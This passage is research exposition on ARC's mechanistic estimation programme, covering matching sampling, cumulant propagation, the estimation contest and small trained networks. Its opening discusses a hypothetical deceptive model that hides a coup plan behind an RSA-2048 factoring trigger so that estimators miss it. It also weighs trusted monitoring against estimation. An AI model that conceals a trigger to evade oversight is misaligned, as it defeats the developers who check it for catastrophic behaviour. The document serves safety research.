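A deceptive model can make a plan that depends on a solution it doesn't have. In Christiano's example, a model waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048 before attempting a coup. The model can't factor the number either. It only has to check the factors by multiplying them, and to expect that people will one day have enough computing power to find them.

Randomising details of the inputs, as Hilton suggests for the 2032 model, doesn't help here. An estimator that reads the weights could correctly put p at about 10⁻³⁰⁸ for random digits, while the real chance that the trigger appears during the model's lifetime might be close to 1. Matolcsi adds that if developers trained the model to lower the estimate, this contribution would be too small to distinguish from the noise and probably wouldn't change the plan.

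If developers found RSA-2048 stored in the weights, they could replace it with a number whose factors they know and see what the model does. But they would first need a reason to look for it, and a p of 10⁻³⁰⁸ wouldn't give them one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conceded in 2024 that wider input distributions won't catch every such case. It mentions a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle it predicts someone will solve, and one that predicts the future from "arcane sociological principles". ARC hopes to understand the inputs as well as the model does, so that whenever the model predicts a particular opportunity, the estimate includes that prediction. For RSA-2048, the estimator would need the model's forecast that the factors will appear, rather than the factors themselves, and would have to use that forecast in place of the chance of finding them at random.

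ARC gave no method for doing this. Winer's plan to learn the input distribution from examples doesn't provide one, because no example collected before someone factors the number will contain the factors. Christiano's plan to learn the same facts about the world as the model might capture the general knowledge of computing behind the forecast, but the estimator would still have to turn that knowledge into a probability for this particular trigger, which again looks a lot like ELK.

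### Whether a monitor would do as well

Developers could also have a weaker, trusted model check each output as it appears, which is called trusted monitoring. A reader of ARC's 2024 post argued that if the catastrophe detector C is only a single run of a weak model, it would take little enough compute to run on every output, and monitoring would then solve most of the problems that ARC's estimates are meant to solve.

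ARC answered that a monitor can only flag an action that the model has already proposed, and in some situations there may be no safe alternative. It can't produce a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The reader accepted this but pointed out that both approaches need a detector that the model can't easily fool. ARC agreed. A monitor with a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would let almost all catastrophic actions through, but ARC said that chance would probably be enough for an estimator.

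The estimator therefore has an advantage when the detector is poor, but monitoring is much more attractive when the detector needs little compute and catches most catastrophes, since monitoring doesn't depend on solving an open research problem.

A better detector would probably reason at length before giving its verdict, which would make it harder for an estimator to analyse. If a model with 80 layers wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the estimator would have to work through 800,000 layers, and at every token the model would choose one word and discard the other candidates. The reader doubted that any of ARC's methods could show that all this reasoning reliably ends in the right verdict. ARC's intuition was that the extra difficulty is probably manageable, because handling even one pass through a network is already very hard and would require similar techniques, but nobody has developed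 those techniques yet.

### The odds that ARC gives itself

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that explaining what a neural network does isn't much harder than training it to do it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. Matolcsi puts the chance at about zero, although he thinks the work may produce something useful.

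A 10% chance could still justify the effort. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that there is now a meaningful risk that AI capabilities will accelerate rapidly and lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He expects that if ARC's plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has been working on tiny networks trained on simple tasks that involve no facts about the outside world, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano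 says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest of these networks.

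## Matching random sampling as a formal standard

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete test than explaining everything a network does. Under this test, an estimator that reads a network's weights should be at least as accurate as random sampling given the same amount of computation. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an estimator exists for every kind of network. The principle is loose enough to be compatible with all the hardness results, but this looseness also means it guarantees nothing about rare events.

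### The conjecture in symbols

Let f be the network to be analysed, such as C∘M, and let θ be its weights. Split its input into two strings of random bits, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to find the average output over x for a given context:

μ(c) = E_x[f_θ(c, x)]

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every architecture (a network's design, apart from its weights) has an estimator G that works as follows. For every θ there is some advice π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

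1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes no more time than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x f_θ(c, x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The number ε sets the budget at 1/ε² runs, so ε = 0.001 means a million runs. When a developer averages N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of a single run divided by N. With N = 1/ε², this equals the right-hand side of the error condition. G therefore has to be as accurate as sampling at every budget, up to a constant factor in running time.

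The contexts prevent the advice from simply containing the answer, as it could have in ARC's first attempt at a statement, where G had to estimate only one average. With a 100-bit context there are about 10³⁰ averages, too many to list, and the advice is fixed before anyone draws c. G can therefore do well only if the advice describes something about the network that helps in most contexts.

ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts because requiring it in every context would be too demanding. For example, if the context were a computer program that f runs on x, G would have to analyse arbitrary programs without any advice about them.

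The limit on the advice's length is mainly practical. ARC wants to learn the advice alongside the weights, so updating it should take no longer than updating them. ARC also thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for a network to have much more structure than its own weights could hold.

Nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely, so the conjecture isn't fully formal. Michael Winer's rule of thumb, in his overview of the Alignment Research Center's research, is never to assume that behaviour you haven't examined resembles behaviour you have. Suppose a network has n input bits, a rough calculation puts its average output at 0, and G then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator that has found no structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs should return only 100/2ⁿ. It may choose the inputs at random, as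 long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

### Why ARC expects a match, and only a match

ARC argues that an estimator barred from generalising could keep up with one that generalises freely, because any discrepancy large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. For example, if a quick calculation puts the average output of a circuit with 100 input bits at 0.5 but the true average is 0.49, about 10,000 samples would reveal the difference.

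One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the advice could describe. Another is that only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. G can still check all the combinations if the advice lists those ten bits.

The ten-bit circuit also shows why ARC requires only that an estimator match sampling. With a budget of 512 runs, G can check half the combinations and guess ½ for each of the rest. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. If the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, then without advice no detector of rare events that works on every network can improve on sampling by a fixed power.

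### Advice that someone can find

Advice is useful only if it can be found, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, called "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices of training data. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s), in at most a constant times T's running time. The error condition is the same as before, except that the average is over seeds as well as contexts. If T and E both have unlimited time, this becomes the original conjecture, because T can pick the worst possible weights and E can pick the most helpful advice.

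This version makes the informal argument from training precise because E has access to the training process and builds up the advice while T builds up the weights. If E takes as long as T, developers spend twice as much on a trained network, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

G doesn't have to check the advice. ARC gives the example of a T that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. E can detect this, but there may be no short proof of it, so G has to rely on the advice without verifying it. This is reasonable when the developers wrote E themselves.

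### Why the conjecture survives NP-hardness and what it leaves out

Sampling meets the running-time and error conditions for any network without advice, so those conditions can't conflict with NP-hardness. The conjecture is only that a mechanistic estimator can meet them too.

The error condition is also very loose when p is small. For a network that outputs 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose for simplicity that p is the same in every context. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of p², which is acceptable whenever

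p² ≤ ε²p(1 − p), or 1/ε² ≤ (1 − p)/p.

So G can answer 0 until its budget reaches about 1/p runs. For a network translated from a formula with n variables and one satisfying assignment, p = 2⁻ⁿ, so 0 remains an acceptable answer until G has enough time to try all 2ⁿ assignments. The conjecture therefore never requires an efficient method for satisfiability.

For a developer worried about rare catastrophes, this is a serious weakness. Here is what the error condition allows when p = 10⁻¹²:

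| Budget, in runs | Largest permitted error | Is 0 an acceptable answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | Yes |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | No |

With a budget of a million runs, G could return anything from 0 to 10⁻⁹. That range includes the p of both the deceptive model in the earlier illustration (10⁻¹²) and the harmless one (10⁻³⁰), so G could not distinguish them.

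ARC's interest in rare events therefore depends on the hope that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling even on networks whose structure gives it little help will do much better on networks with a lot of structure. ARC expects this to happen, and it expects trained networks to have a lot of structure. The detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions is the sort of case ARC has in mind. But the conjecture doesn't imply this, because an estimator could match sampling on every network, use structure only to refine its estimates of common events, and still estimate 0 for every rare one. Whether good mechanistic estimators also handle rare events well has to be tested.

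### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's argument for the matching sampling principle depends on the assumption that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. Eric Neyman's 2025 computational no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version of this assumption for random circuits. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) states it for reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and the rare property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

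There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we would expect about 2ⁿ of them to. The chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), which is already around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ when n = 10. A circuit with the property would therefore be an extreme coincidence unless something about its design caused the property.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier that reads a circuit and a proposed explanation and accepts or rejects the explanation. Every circuit with the property must have an explanation that the verifier accepts. For 99% of random circuits, the verifier must reject every explanation.

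The verifier can therefore be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits, far more than have the property. If no errors were allowed, the conjecture would almost certainly be false. A formula can be translated into a circuit that has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a verifier that made no errors would provide short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proofs.

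Dunbar and Aaronson think a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. A disproof would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models.

Dunbar and Aaronson's own result is a step towards a version for neural networks. The calculation above works only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Earlier work had proved this near-independence for random reversible circuits, and Dunbar and Aaronson ask when it holds for networks with random weights.

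Whether two inputs become more or less correlated as they pass through the layers depends on the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its total. If two inputs to a very wide ReLU network have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation rises to about 0.61 after one layer and about 0.68 after two. It keeps rising towards 1, so a deep ReLU network responds to all inputs in much the same way. If we subtract 0.4 from every ReLU's output, which makes its average zero, the correlation instead falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation shrinks towards zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a standard bell curve is zero. The derivation ignores some small effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth.

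For these networks, they propose a different rare property, that no input in a given set makes every output negative. This version is also a conjecture, so neither the circuit version nor the network version has been proved.

### Tracking more than means and covariances

ARC's strongest result on the matching sampling principle is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

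Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how the distribution differs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. For example, if a standard Gaussian passes through a ReLU, the output has a mean of 0.40, a variance of 0.34 and a third cumulant of 0.33. Covariance propagation discards the third cumulant, which contains information about the long right-hand tail, where the Gaussian approximation was badly inaccurate.

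Cumulant propagation keeps more of this information:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K. At the start, each input has a variance of 1 and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. At each layer, the network multiplies the incoming values by weights and adds them up. Update every cumulant to match. This step adds no error of its own, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from those of its parts.
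3. Replace each ReLU with a polynomial that fits it well for typical values of that unit's total. For a total z with mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z².
4. Use the polynomials to calculate the cumulants of the outputs, keeping only the largest terms of a long formula.
5. Repeat for the remaining layers, then return the means of the final outputs.

ARC introduced the basic method in 2022, but its simplest form does not match sampling because it makes an error when the same unit occurs twice in a cumulant. Suppose two units have totals with variance 1 and covariance c. The first two terms of the formula give the covariance of their ReLU outputs as 0.25c + 0.08c². In a network of width n, c is typically about 1/√n. For a width of 256 that is 1/16, and the two terms are accurate to within one part in 100,000. Setting c = 1 should give the variance of a single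 unit's output, but the result is 3% too low at any width.

Wu and colleagues fix this by working with powers of the activation function, which lets them calculate each unit's own variance directly. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order of cumulants. With these changes, the squared error shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ in wide networks, but when they removed both, the error stopped shrinking with width.

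Storing the cumulants is also difficult. At width 256, there are about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering of the units. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to represent the highest-order table when K is at least 3, which makes the algorithm about n times faster without changing its answers.

### What the theorem and the experiments establish

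To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation needs time proportional to only n/ε², which is n times faster. The proof applies under these conditions:

- The weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, a standard way to initialise a network before training.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
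- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLUs, though Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proof to general activation functions.
- ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some power of 1/n.
- The error is an average over random weights.

The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular width, but Wu and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks, comparing its estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was usually between 10 and 100. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

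Depth makes estimation harder because each layer's estimate builds on the previous layer's approximations. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by 16 when K = 4. Sampling takes twice as long on a network twice as deep, but its error relative to the variance of a run doesn't change. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or at very high precision on a narrow network.

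The savings are also in arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

The experiment most relevant to catastrophic risk tested estimates of rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the total exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. They gave their algorithm, cumulant propagation, roughly as much computation as 5,695 samples take. Sampling with that budget does worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error of under 30% at probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶, 100 times below that threshold. It was more accurate than all the alternatives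 they tried until the probability fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below the threshold.

This supports ARC's further hope, because the matching sampling principle would have allowed an answer of 0 in all these cases. But the support is limited, because each total in a wide random network is close to Gaussian, and the rare event is just the far end of that distribution, not the result of a mechanism that specifically produces it. A deceptive model's catastrophes would come from such a mechanism, and their p could be a million or more times smaller.

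Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples, possibly because the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

### Halfspaces, formulas and permanents

ARC has also matched sampling on some simpler problems with random structure. One is to estimate the probability that a random point on a sphere lies on the positive side of all k random directions. This equals the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. The point must satisfy k conditions at once, so the probability is the average of a product of k functions, each equal to 0 or 1.

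The Alignment Research Center's method multiplies in one function at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial to keep the calculation manageable. At the end, it computes the polynomial's average exactly. Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to compete with sampling. Choosing better building blocks for the polynomials reduces this to nearly 1/ε².

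The same approach works for the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random CNF. It also works for the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. (The permanent resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. For a table of 0s and 1s showing which pairings are permitted, it counts the perfect matchings.)

The result for random CNFs is consistent with Feige's hypothesis that typical unsatisfiable formulas are hard to refute, because an estimate of 0 can match sampling on such formulas without proving that they have no solution. The method is informative only for formulas that random assignments satisfy fairly often.

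ARC doesn't yet have a general solution for directions drawn from an uneven distribution, or for directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on these methods. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, each entry reads the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average output of every unit. AIcrowd scores entries on their squared error in the last layer and rewards those that use less of their computing budget. Entries may use any method, including sampling, but ARC said in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

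The details below come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last row assumes that one run takes about two operations per weight.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network, in arithmetic operations | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
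| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Sampled runs the budget would pay for | About 65,000 | About 65,000 |

There were no final results as of early October 2026. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on networks the participants had not seen, and Phase 2 was due to close on 17 October. But AIcrowd has said the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, reducing the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

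A participant who goes by the name skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, explains how one of the strong Phase 1 entries works:

1. The networks have no added constants, so doubling an input doubles the output. The effect of an input's length can therefore be calculated exactly, and only its direction needs sampling.
2. Instead of random directions, use 66,048 directions spaced so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 5.
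3. Use the weights to correct the means after the first layer and the variances in the second.
4. Run a small pilot of 1,344 inputs to find units that are almost never active, and skip most of the work for those units.

The participant reports a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, using 41% of the budget. Cumulant propagation reportedly had an error about 28 times larger on the same kind of network, even with three times the full budget. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), another entry that uses the same kind of evenly spaced points, scored about four times better than ordinary sampling.

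The best-documented entries mostly use better sampling and make some use of the weights. They aren't mechanistic by Winer's rule of thumb, because they assume the chosen inputs are representative of the rest. skibidi toilet calculates that polynomials up to degree 5 account for only about 36% of the variation in the networks' outputs, so most of the answer still depends on that assumption.

An experiment in the same write-up may help explain why approximate methods do so much worse on deep networks. Adding a 0.2% error to the second layer's variances made the squared error in the last layer about four times larger. Cumulant propagation makes small approximations at every layer, and the resulting errors may build up in a similar way.

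All these figures come from the participants themselves, and they may not describe the eventual winners. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey posted on the contest's forum, notes that most high-scoring entries are unpublished. One participant went through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that beat their own, nearly all without a public explanation.

So far, the known mechanistic methods have done worse than sampling on 32-layer networks, even with random weights, and 32 layers is not especially deep by modern standards. The contest doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, though, since somebody may still find a mechanistic method that works on deep networks.

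### From random weights to trained ones

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random, and the inductive step is to update the estimator each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation can't yet do this update. It leaves out high-order cumulants because they are small in wide random networks, but training can make particular ones large and important. ARC suspects that advice could specify which of them to track.

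The first trained network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) seriously attempted has one very wide hidden layer, with random weights before it and trained weights after it. ARC approximates this network by a polynomial and supplies its coefficients as advice, which ARC believes it can learn during training. The average output is then an infinite sum of combinations of these coefficients. In 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for a method for more moderate sizes.

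Networks in which every layer is trained are harder still, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most are recurrent neural networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and apply the same weights at each step. For ARC, explaining such a network means producing a good mechanistic estimate of how often it is right.

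| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Estimate the accuracy far more efficiently than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly match sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Explain part of the network, but not match sampling |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network scores each position and picks the one with the higher score. The plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and the difference between the scores is linear in each. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the difference is almost proportional to the first number minus the second, but the two coefficients differ in size by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in a thin wedge where the numbers are nearly equal. The wedge covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of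 the plane, or one part in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match the accuracy of this estimate.

ARC also has a stricter test of understanding, called surprise accounting. It adds up how unlikely each fact used in the explanation would have been by chance, in bits, along with any surprise left over at the end. A fact with a one in two chance counts as one bit. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients contribute 4, and the two near-equalities contribute 22. The total of 40 is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. (Paul Christiano's statement that ARC can't fully explain even its simplest trained networks seems to conflict with this. He may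 have meant that no general algorithm can produce such explanations, since ARC worked this one out by hand.)

Checking regions one by one won't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network but is less sure.

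The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, and ARC has worked out roughly what five of them do. One holds the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. Others hold the largest number with a different position left out, which helps because when the overall largest number is left out, the largest remaining number is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-hidden-unit network by hand, and it is right 99% of the time. This gives ARC a good way to do the task, but ARC still doesn't know how the trained network does it. The other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC has not worked out how the small errors in its description of the first five add up.

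ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate matched sampling on this network, and it has invited other researchers to try. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network.
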